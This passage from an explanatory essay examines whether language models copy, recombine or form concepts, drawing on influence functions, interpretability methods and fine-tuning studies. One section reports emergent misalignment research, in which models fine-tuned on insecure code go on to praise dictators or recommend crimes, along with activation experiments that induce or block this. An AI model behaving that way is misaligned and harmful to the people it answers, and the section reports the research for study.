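- gᵢ is a gradient. For each weight, it gives the rate at which the penalty on document i changes as that weight changes.
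- q is the gradient of f, so it gives the same information for the answer.
- H, the Hessian, describes how the slope of the average training penalty changes as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the document's push on the weights into an estimated movement, which is larger in directions where the penalty is nearly flat.

The score is high if the document pushed the weights in a direction that also made the answer more likely.

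Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and always predicts that number. Its penalty for a training number x is (θ − x)²/2. If the training numbers are 2, 4 and 9, the best weight is their average, 5. Let f be the prediction itself, so q = 1. H is also 1, and the gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4. The formula estimates that removing the 9 would change the prediction by −4/3, or about −1.3. The true change is −2, since the average of 2 and 4 is 3. The estimate is poor because the 9 is a third of the data, but it would be almost exact for one number among thousands.

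Language models are much less convenient. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, list the approximations they needed:

- The formula treats the effect of removing a document as a straight line, and in its basic form it assumes that training has reached the lowest possible penalty. Developers stop training large models earlier, so the formula estimates how the trained model would respond to a small change in a document's importance, which can differ from the effect of retraining.
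- For 7 billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries. The researchers used an estimate called EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent and makes further simplifications within each layer. They calculated it from a sample of 100,000 documents.
- The estimate covers only part of the network. It treats attention, the part that draws on earlier tokens, as fixed.
- The researchers compressed q to save memory.
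- They scored only pretraining documents, although post-trained versions of the models had written the answers.

The formula also estimates a change in an answer's probability, whereas people usually want to know whether the answer would still be right.

### Answers to facts, procedures for sums

Ruis and colleagues used influence functions on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7, slopes of lines through two points, and simple equations. For every question, they ranked the same 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the model's whole answer, including its written steps.

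| | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer found in the 500 most influential documents, 7-billion model | 55% | 7.4% |
| Answer found in the 500 most influential documents, 35-billion model | 30% | 0% |
| Influence of the same document on different questions | mostly unrelated | often similar if the questions are of the same type |

For the question about the world's tallest mountain, the most influential document was a trivia list that included the height of Everest. For (5 + 4) × 2, a document containing "4+5=9" ranked only 2,140th, but a page of solved order-of-operations exercises was among the ten most influential documents for 11 of the 20 sums. Documents that give the slope formula, or code for it, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

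This is what the template account predicts for reasoning. The documents that mattered most showed how to do the kind of calculation a question required, and they mattered about equally whatever the numbers were. If the models had been copying, documents containing the exact calculations should have ranked highest. Shared wording doesn't explain much of this, because document scores were mostly uncorrelated across control questions that looked similar but required no calculation. Scores for different types of reasoning were also mostly unrelated, which suggests separate procedures more than one general ability. But the results don't rule out the concept account, because a model would presumably learn a concept of slope from the same pages.

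A sceptic can object that 5 million documents are a small part of the training data, and the exact calculations may be in the rest. Ruis and colleagues reply that for 13 of the 20 sums, their sample did include documents containing steps of the answer, but these had little influence. This reply is good for sums but weaker for slopes and equations, where they found only three such steps.

### Do the estimates predict what retraining does?

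Ruis and colleagues checked their method by fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples. When they removed the 2,000 examples the method ranked most influential and trained again, accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% after removing 2,000 at random. Removing the examples chosen by a simpler method, which compares gradients without using H, lowered accuracy almost as much, to 43%. This supports their method for fine-tuning data, but their conclusions concern pretraining, where the same experiment would have taken far too much computation.

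Later results are mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which influence estimates for large language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting examples. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a common measure that uses 100 models, each trained on a different random half of the data. For each half, researchers add up the influence scores of its documents, then check whether the totals put the 100 models in the right order. A method can do well on this test and still be wrong about individual documents.

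Dai and colleagues found that influence estimates for groups of sentences agreed well with the results of retraining. They studied 15 English grammatical constructions in models with 67 million weights. For each construction, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus), and trained again. For all 15 constructions in all five models, accuracy on new test sentences fell further than it did after they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The median extra loss was about 12 points. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 reduced accuracy less than removing the most influential ones.

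These sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than random sentences did, but they at least partly met the structural conditions for the construction 4.7 times as often (again a median). Under the word-statistics account of how the models learned the grammar, we would expect shared words to matter most. The template account fits better, provided that a template can be a partial sentence structure that the model combines with others.

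Facts are harder to trace to training sentences than grammatical constructions are. Sindlinger and colleagues took facts that their model had learned only when the relevant sentences were in the data, and checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. Among the ten highest-scoring sentences for each Wikipedia fact, at most 26% mentioned both names in the fact, and with one method about two thirds mentioned only one. The best figure for a grammatical construction was 86%. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a particular document taught the model a fact. Ruis and colleagues' comparison between types of question depends on patterns across millions of scores, so it is probably more reliable than any single document's rank.

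### Teaching a model a rule or a fact

Fine-tuning lets a tester decide exactly what the new training data contains. The tester can include examples of a rule but not the rule itself, or "A is B" but not "B is A", and then ask the model for what was left out.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) used five tasks in which no single training example contained the answer. In one task, each example gave only an input to a function and its output. For an invented function called "rul", the examples might show 3 becoming 11 and 10 becoming 32. After training, models could define such a function (here, 3x + 2), invert it (an output of 20 requires an input of 6) and combine it with other functions. They did this without examples in the prompt and without writing out their reasoning. Models trained on the results of single coin flips could also state whether the coin was biased.

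Neither copying nor statistics about the new text can explain this, because the training examples never define "rul". But the web contains many functions of the form ax + b with their definitions, so fine-tuning may only have attached a new name to a template or concept the model already had.

The reversal curse supports the opposite conclusion. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". They fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" (described in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, 2024). When a prompt gave the description and asked for the name, the right name was no more likely than a random one. A model that applied a concept of identity to these facts should have managed both directions, so the failure supports the view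 that the model learns links between words in a fixed order.

But the training task is part of the cause. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to predict the film from the director's name, but never the name from the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. Changing the fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues found that training on each text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact, also helped greatly. They argue that more data alone doesn't solve the problem, since most facts are rare even in trillions of tokens.

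The two findings are compatible. All the examples of a function follow one rule, and the model probably learned during pretraining how to invert such rules. Nothing connects an invented director with an invented film except the sentences that mention them together.

Both findings come from papers published in 2023 and 2024 that tested models which are now old, so they may not hold for current ones. A chatbot's correct answer to a reversed question about a real celebrity is weak evidence, because its training text may state the fact in both directions. A tester would have to fine-tune the current model on newly invented people and functions.

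### When narrow training has broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. This effect, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on many subjects, is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives Betley and colleagues' rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues' training examples presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

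The accounts predict different results:

| Account | Answers to questions unrelated to code | The same code, presented as course material |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | no change, apart from stray pieces of code | no change |
| Word statistics | change only where a question shares words with the training examples | almost the same effect |
| Template: "when someone asks for help, give a harmful answer" | harmful advice, but little change in questions of other kinds | little effect, if the examples no longer fit the pattern |
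| Concept of a reckless or malicious speaker | harmful answers on many subjects and in many forms | little effect |

Copying and simple word statistics explain these results poorly. Choosing between the template and concept accounts is harder, because stories and forums contain many reckless speakers, and a flexible enough template for such a speaker would also change the model's behaviour on many subjects. Evidence from inside the models helps distinguish the two accounts.

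Several studies found signs of a shared internal state. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites work in which separately fine-tuned models had similar activation directions associated with misalignment, and changing the activations along these directions changed the models' behaviour. It adds that it is unclear whether the models use the same components to produce this behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Adjusting its activations with an "honesty" direction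 taken from the original model lowered the rate to 20–25%.

These results suggest that fine-tuning uses something the model already contains, so narrow training data can have a broad effect. If the model already represents reckless speakers, training on bad code may make that representation more active, and everything the model associates with such speakers becomes more likely. If the model has no such representation, fine-tuning would have to build one from examples of code alone.

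To separate these possibilities, a tester needs to find the state before fine-tuning and then block it during fine-tuning. Nadaf did this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model. Before any harmful training, he had the model read the same answers twice, once after the speaker was described as dangerously reckless and once after the same speaker was described as careful. Because the answers were identical, differences in the activations reflected the description. He repeated this for four subjects and found a largely shared set of directions.

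He then fine-tuned the model while removing the part of its activations that lay along these directions. The rate of misaligned answers was 0%, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Removing an equal number of random directions made no difference. Adding the reckless directions to the original model without fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while adding random directions at the same strength had no such effect.

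The addition is good evidence that the model could already behave this way before it was trained on the new data. The blocking experiment is less conclusive, because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training examples, and that alone may have prevented the broad effect. A more conclusive result would be a model that still learns to write flawed code but doesn't become reckless about anything else. Nadaf also started from a post-trained model, so the reckless state could have come from pretraining or post-training.

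His model also did not reproduce the original contrast between the two presentations of the code. In his fine-tuning runs, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. He did find a small difference in the expected direction when he measured how the first step of training would change the probabilities of misaligned answers. All these results come from one model and one researcher.

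*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that the reason for the broad effect is still contested, and that the measured rates depend on which model judges the answers and on the threshold for calling them misaligned. It pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one and also measures the model's general abilities, since fine-tuning can cause bad answers by damaging the model.

With a closed model, a tester can run a simpler version of these controls by fine-tuning three copies, one on insecure code, one on the same code with an innocent purpose, and one on secure code of similar length. The tester then asks all three the same unrelated questions. If only the first copy gives harmful answers, neither fine-tuning in general nor the flawed code alone explains the change. That would suggest that the implied intention contributed, but the tester would need access to the activations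 to learn whether the model represented that intention before fine-tuning.

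## What evidence for abstract internal concepts adds

To learn whether a model represented something before fine-tuning, or represents it at all, a tester has to examine the activations. A state inside the model is good evidence for the concept account if it meets three conditions:

- **Readout:** the tester can tell from the activations whether the state is present.
- **Recurrence:** the state appears whenever the text calls for it, in different wordings, layouts or languages, and seldom otherwise.
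- **Control:** altering the state changes the output in the way that its supposed meaning predicts.

Suppose a tester thinks a model represents "protector" when it completes the altered proverb about the cat. Readout requires that the tester can tell the guard version from the hunter version by the activations. Recurrence requires the same state to appear with the farm log or with a Welsh translation. Control requires that weakening the state in the guard version moves the answer from "hide" towards "play".

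### Probes, and information the model doesn't use

A probe is a small program that a tester trains to predict some property of a text from the model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, and the tester adjusts w and b until positive scores go with one property and negative scores with the other. For example, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0, activations of (3, 1) score 5 and activations of (1, 4) score −2. If a probe trained on English prompts also works on Welsh ones, it meets both the readout and recurrence conditions.

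A probe can't meet the control condition, because it only reads the model's activations. It may even find information that the model never uses. One way this can happen is that the probe does the computation itself. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, faced this problem with small models that add four-digit numbers. A linear probe that memorises which leading digits go together is already good at predicting the leading digit of the sum, so a successful probe wouldn't show that the model had added anything. They instead used the logit lens, which takes the model's own last step, where final activations are turned into token scores, and applies it to activations from an earlier layer. It needs no extra training, so it can't learn to add.

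The other possibility is that the information is in the activations but no later layer uses it for the task. The activations for a sentence about a Portuguese novelist may encode her nationality because it might help predict a later sentence, even if it doesn't help predict the next word. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this point about probes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, although they work for a company that offers its own model as the alternative.

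### Altering the activations

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, explain it with two prompts:

- Clean: "Hot -> Cold : Big -> Small : Clean -> ?"
- Corrupted: "House -> Cold : Eagle -> Small : Clean -> ?"

The clean prompt calls for "dirty", while the corrupted one no longer shows any relation between the words. The tester runs the corrupted prompt but replaces the output of one component with its output from clean runs, then calculates

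effect = P(dirty | corrupted, with the patch) − P(dirty | corrupted)

If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.31 (invented figures), the effect is 0.29, so something in that component affects the answer. The copied activations may carry the idea of an opposite, but they may also carry an instruction such as "answer with one word" or "answer with an adjective". Copying them from a French prompt or a multiple-choice question would narrow down the possibilities.

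Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations, with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Testers often compute the direction v by subtracting the average activations for texts without a property from the average for texts with it, much as Nadaf compared reckless and careful speakers. Steering with v can meet the control condition, but some successes are weak evidence of an abstract concept. For example, if v makes the word "bridge" more likely, the model will write about bridges whether v represents bridges or just the word.

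Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers held Claude 3 Sonnet's internal state for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its usual maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the state affects the output, but the setting was too far outside the normal range to show what the state usually does. Researchers could test that better by changing the state by a normal amount and predicting a consequence that doesn't mention the concept, such as a different number of legs when "spider" becomes "ant".

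### Finding states without knowing what to look for

Patching a single neuron rarely isolates a concept, because most neurons respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This works because any one text involves few of these concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the overlapping directions. It approximates the activations as a sum of features, h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction and each a is an amount of zero or more. Training minimises

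‖h − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first part penalises errors in the approximation. The second penalises total feature activation, which leaves most features at zero for any text. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

Beckmann and Queloz mention a feature for transit infrastructure that responds to ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Another responds to the word for eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to lines of code that draw eyes on a screen. A colon and the word "eye" have no letters in common, so shared spelling can't explain why the feature responds to both.

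The labels are often less reliable than these examples suggest. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, review a project in which GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. A second program then predicted each neuron's activations from its description, and only about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more on a scale where 1 is perfect. The survey also cites work in which sparse features did worse than linear probes, although such features should be easier to describe than neurons. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that an autoencoder may split one concept into several features or pick up statistical artefacts.

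| Method | Readout | Recurrence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | yes | yes, if it works on wordings outside its training examples | no |
| Activation patching | no, it finds where an effect arises but not what the state represents | only if the copied activations come from another wording | yes |
| Steering | no, the tester needs a direction beforehand | yes, if one direction works in many wordings | yes |
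| Sparse features | yes, if the label is right | yes, by checking which texts activate the feature | only together with steering or patching |

### A board inferred from lists of moves

In the best-known early result, from 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small Transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello that named only squares. The model learned to continue games with legal moves, and probes could read from its activations which squares were empty and which held black or white discs. When the researchers altered the activations to change the colour of a disc, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for some boards that no real game can reach.

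The original probes were non-linear, and linear ones had done poorly. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked well when trained to identify discs belonging to the player about to move, rather than black and white discs. A probe may therefore fail because the tester chose the wrong property.

Othello-GPT is hard to explain with word statistics, because most games soon reach a sequence of moves that nobody has played before. It also slightly weakens Bender and Koller's argument, because the model recovered the state of a board that its training text never described. But the moves determine the board exactly, and little text on the web is so closely tied to what it describes. The result shows that prediction training can produce an internal representation of this kind, but not how often it does so when the training text is ordinary language.

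For ordinary language, some of the best evidence came from Anthropic in 2025. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced the features that contributed to each answer. Features for smallness and for oppositeness were largely the same in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model gave a synonym in the language of the prompt. This intervention is stronger evidence than the tracing, because it was done on the model itself, while the tracing relied on a simplified substitute.

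### Swapping a spider for an ant

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another Anthropic study, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a three-step method called the Jacobian lens to look for states that would let a model name a concept, whether or not it does so.

1. For the activations h at one layer, calculate how a tiny change in each number would change the model's final activations, at the same token and at later ones. This gives a table of rates, called a Jacobian.
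2. Average these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts. The average, J, leaves out effects that depend on one particular context.
3. To read new activations, multiply them by J and apply the model's usual last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

The top-ranked tokens are those that these activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. The method also yields a direction for each token, so the researchers can swap two concepts. For example, if the activations extend 6 units along "spider" and 1 along "ant" (invented figures), the researchers change these values to 1 and 6 and leave everything else unchanged.

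One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the researchers swapped "spider" and "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed as predicted in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

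The "ant" direction may partly encode "6". To check this, they also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests the model works out the animal before the number of legs.

Another experiment tested whether different questions draw on the same internal state. The researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was made twice as strong. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures came where the lens had barely detected the original concept,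 so either the model handles those concepts differently or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

They also returned to the opposite of "small" in Chinese. In the middle layers, the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing the directions for these English words with those for "long" and "longer" changed the output to the Chinese word for "long".

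A sceptic can describe all this as separate templates for capitals, languages and legs that take their contents from a shared slot. That description seems fair, but it already includes most of the concept account, since many procedures can use the shared slot and it has the same effect in each.

### What the model does without these states

The swaps didn't affect every task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in one language and swapped that language for another inside the model. When they swapped Spanish for French, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish.

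The lens had detected "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks. A probe would have found it in the continuation task too, and a tester might have concluded that the model was using it to choose the next word. The experiment used only eight passages, but the difference was nearly complete.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to produce. Accuracy on the questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to almost zero under the heaviest version of this removal. The model also got much worse at decoding shift ciphers and completing analogies. Its scores hardly changed on judging sentiment, finding answers in a passage and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Its performance on school arithmetic dropped much less when it could write out its steps.

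So a high score on a multiple-choice exam may not depend on the states that carry intermediate steps. But the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so this doesn't show that the model answers those questions by copying or counting words. A model could easily have a state for "the year after the war ended", which no single token names.

### Outside checks

Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the same models. The company invited comments from specialists and published them together in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One commentator, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, had also tried to replicate some of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model.

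Nanda found the main claim convincing: models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, and the lens gives partial access to it. But his replication had mixed results. It reproduced the multilingual result, while tests on planning rhymes and on arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the setup or because Qwen is a weaker model. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept.

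That last result fits a simpler explanation. Suppose the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could then combine "French" and "capital" at the same time, with no separate step to identify France. Swapping France for China would still change the answer. Nanda thinks this may have happened with his Qwen questions, which were perhaps too easy. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation for Claude.

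He also has doubts about the multilingual result. English and Chinese words with the same meaning may have similar directions, and English words may rank higher in the lens only because they are more common. The claim that the model "thinks in English" would then be too strong, but similar directions for "big" in two languages would still be evidence of something shared.

The cognitive scientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache focus on the comparison with the "global workspace", their theory of how the human brain makes information consciously available. They see close parallels, but also differences such as the lack of sustained recurrent activity. The evidence about spiders and France does not depend on this comparison.

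### Arithmetic from many small rules

Other findings count against neat internal concepts. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of several language models that do simple sums. They found many neurons that each follow a narrow rule, rather than a general procedure for addition or a store of memorised sums. For example, a neuron may become active when one of the numbers falls within a certain range and raise the scores of answers that fit. No single rule gives the answer, but enough of them together usually do. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and it accounted for most of the models' accuracy.

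This is a kind of recombination, but the model is combining rules about numbers rather than pieces of text, which the word "parrot" doesn't usually suggest. A model that adds this way should make errors where few rules apply or where several point to the wrong answer. A model that had learned column addition shouldn't make such errors.

Gurnee and colleagues found that when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers, in the order that the calculation requires. This is compatible with Nikankin and colleagues' findings, because the lens shows which intermediate results the model holds, while they studied how a model gets from one number to the next. A bag of heuristics could have produced the 21. The two groups also studied different models, so nobody has shown that both descriptions apply to the same one.

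### No common state for "previous" and "next"

Opiełka and colleagues tested the recurrence condition directly, in Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights. They required a state f(x) to stay the same when the tester changes the form of a task but not its concept:

f(t(x)) = f(x)

where t might translate the prompt or turn it into a multiple-choice question. They used prompts with five worked examples, for antonyms in English and French and for categories ("table" and "furniture") in English and Spanish. Each concept also had a multiple-choice version.

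The first vectors tested were "function vectors", which combine the components that activation patching ranks highest. They failed the test because the vectors for multiple-choice prompts resembled each other whether the prompts were about antonyms or categories, and differed from the vectors for open questions about the same concept. The highest-ranked components mattered for producing the answer, but much of what they encoded was the prompt's format.

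They then searched for components whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a concept. Summing the outputs of only three gave a "concept vector" for antonyms that was much more stable. Its average similarity was 0.8 between languages, where 1 means identical direction, and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. To test whether the vector could control the model's behaviour, they made the task ambiguous by mixing antonym examples with translations into French. Adding the antonym vector shifted the model towards antonyms, even when the vector came from French or multiple-choice prompts. However, it worked best at ten times its normal strength and had much less effect without examples in the prompt. In some prompts, the model gave a wrong answer even though the vector represented the right concept.

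"Previous" and "next" had no such vector. The researchers tested them with familiar lists, where Monday leads to Tuesday, and with rows of symbols such as ". big mask . * control . house", where the next word after the star is "control". The activations grouped the prompts by familiar list, or by whether they contained letters or words, rather than by relation. The template account predicts this result, because on that account the model uses one procedure for weekdays and another for finding the word after a star.

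But "the day after Monday" and "the word after the star" may not be one concept. The weekday task requires recalling an order, while the star task requires finding a position on the page, and a person could do both without relying on a common idea of "next". The search also covered only certain components at the last token of the prompt, so a common state may exist elsewhere. The finding is good evidence that these two models, both from 2024, lack a simple, easily detected state for each relation.

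### Concepts made out of associations

All these findings concern what is in a trained model, and the concept account doesn't explain where concepts come from. Language models learn from text, so their concepts would have to come from regularities in text. Training can build a concept from associations, in which case finding either one is no evidence against the other.

Suppose the table below shows how many texts in a corpus contain each pair of seasons. The numbers are invented, and the counts for a season paired with itself are included to complete the table.

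| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Spring | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Autumn | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Now give each season two numbers: winter (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0) and autumn (0, −1). Every count in the table follows from

count = 3 + 2 × (x₁x₂ + y₁y₂)

For winter and summer, this is 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. A program that had to store the table compactly could therefore keep these pairs of numbers instead, which place the seasons in order around a circle. The circle contains only information from the word counts, but a program can use it in ways it can't use the table directly, because a quarter turn always leads to the next season and a half turn to the opposite one.

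Karkada and colleagues (2026) derive this kind of geometry mathematically. Language models' representations of the months lie roughly on a circle, and the researchers trace this to a symmetry in language: how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year.

A language model can represent a relation linearly, meaning that one fixed calculation leads from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" and from other musicians to their instruments. Such a calculation looks like a concept of the relation, and Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that counts of word pairs in the training text predict whether it forms. In OLMo-7B, it consistently formed once the two terms in a relation's facts had occurred together at least about 1,000 times. For GPT-J, an older model, the threshold was about 2,000.

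There is also a theoretical argument. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, prove that under certain assumptions, a model trained to predict the next token will have activations of roughly this form:

f(x) ≈ A × [log p(z | x)] + b

Here x is the text so far and z stands for concepts such as tense or topic. The activations are a weighted mixture of each concept's probability given the text. The proof assumes that hidden, human-interpretable concepts generate the text and that the text so far almost determines them. A sceptic needn't accept this, because whether human concepts are the right way to divide up language is part of the question. Still, the proof makes it hard to argue that next-token prediction *can't* lead to concepts.

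Memorisation and general procedures can be just as closely connected. Du and colleagues trained their addition models on 40,000 sums and gave about 5% of them a random wrong answer, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. A model can only reproduce these answers by memorising them. Early in training, the model gave the correct leading digit for nearly all of the falsified sums, although the training data never included the correct answers. Later it memorised the false answers while still doing well on new problems.

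Even then, the model seems to have kept adding. In the third of its four layers, the logit lens found the correct leading digit for about 50% of the falsified sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. In the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

In a second task, models answered questions like "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some false answers in the training data. A model has to identify Adam's mentor to answer correctly, though it could repeat a memorised false answer without this step. But when the researchers removed the mentor's identity from the activations, the memorised answers also became much less likely.

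These were tiny models, trained from scratch on artificial data. *Reason to Rote* notes that other networks memorise first and generalise later. In such models, at least, the same answer can be both memorised and worked out. Finding a model's answer in a training document doesn't show that the model produced it without reasoning.

### What the outside can reveal about the inside

Most people who argue about chatbots have only the text to go on, and some of the mechanisms they propose are simply too large. Consider a version of Block's lookup table that covers only prompts of 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of prompts is

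50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually put at about 10⁸⁰. Most of these prompts are gibberish, so suppose that only ten tokens make sense at each position. That still leaves 10²⁰ prompts. At one byte per answer, the table would take up about 700 million times as much space as Llama 3.1 70B. If a model gives sensible answers to arbitrary new prompts of this length, it can't be looking them all up.

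This rules out Block's imaginary machine but not recombination, because a small store of pieces can produce an enormous number of outputs. For example, an n-gram model that falls back on shorter sequences gives a next token for every one of the 10⁹⁴ prompts, using a table that fits on a disk.

Addition shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Du and colleagues drew both numbers from 1000 to 4999, which allows 16 million addition problems. Their models trained on 40,000 of these, or 0.25%, so they can't have stored the answers to the rest. But a 200-entry table of the sums of every pair of digits, with and without a carry, would be enough to solve all 16 million when combined with a procedure for moving from one column to the next. Whether that counts as recombining stored pieces or as knowing how to add depends largely on how those terms are defined.

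Black-box tests can also rule out particular kinds of piece that a model might be recombining, as the matched variants and invented languages do for long copied passages and short word sequences. They are less able to distinguish a broad template from a concept. For example, two models might both give correct opposites in English, French and Chinese, one using a separate procedure for each language and the other using a single state for all three. No list of questions that both answer correctly would distinguish them.

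The two models may behave differently after further training. A tester could fine-tune both on an invented pair of opposites in English, teach them the French words, and then ask for the pair in French. The model with a shared state should do better, but this wouldn't be conclusive, because the other model might translate the question into English and the answer back into French. A tester with access to the weights could also alter the state in English and check whether the French answers change too.

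### Levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that the question of whether a language model understands has more than one answer. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected and distinguish three kinds.

| Kind | What the model needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | a feature that connects different manifestations of one thing | the Golden Gate Bridge, in any language or in a photograph |
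| State-of-the-world | links between features that represent facts and follow changes | Michael Jordan is a basketball player |
| Principled | a compact mechanism that replaces many memorised facts | one procedure that produces all the sums |

The board representation in Othello-GPT fits the second kind, since it changes with every move. A bag of heuristics for arithmetic falls short of the third. As evidence that networks can reach the third kind, Beckmann and Queloz cite the sudden shift from memorising to solving new problems. Measures of a network's complexity usually fall at that point, which would be odd if the network were only storing more examples.

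They consider the objection that any system that predicts text well must compress it, and so will contain states that correlate with whatever produced the text. A state that correlates with the bridge isn't necessarily about the bridge. They reply with a stricter standard from recent philosophical work, which requires the state to also help cause the model's behaviour and explain its success at a task. Their own example meets only the causal part of this standard, because a model that claims to be a bridge isn't succeeding at a task. The swap experiments are better support, because the altered state led to the correct answer for a different animal or country.

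Someone who agrees with Bender and Koller will object that even a perfectly organised set of states about bridges has no relation to actual bridges. Beckmann and Queloz partly answer this objection by appealing to theories on which a state represents a thing if some process selected the state for doing that job, and training is such a process. Whether that is enough depends on which theory of meaning is right, and measuring activations will not settle that.

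The framework also depends on its tools. If a sparse autoencoder splits or merges features, researchers may credit a model with a concept that exists only in their analysis, which is a reason to rely most on results that several methods support.

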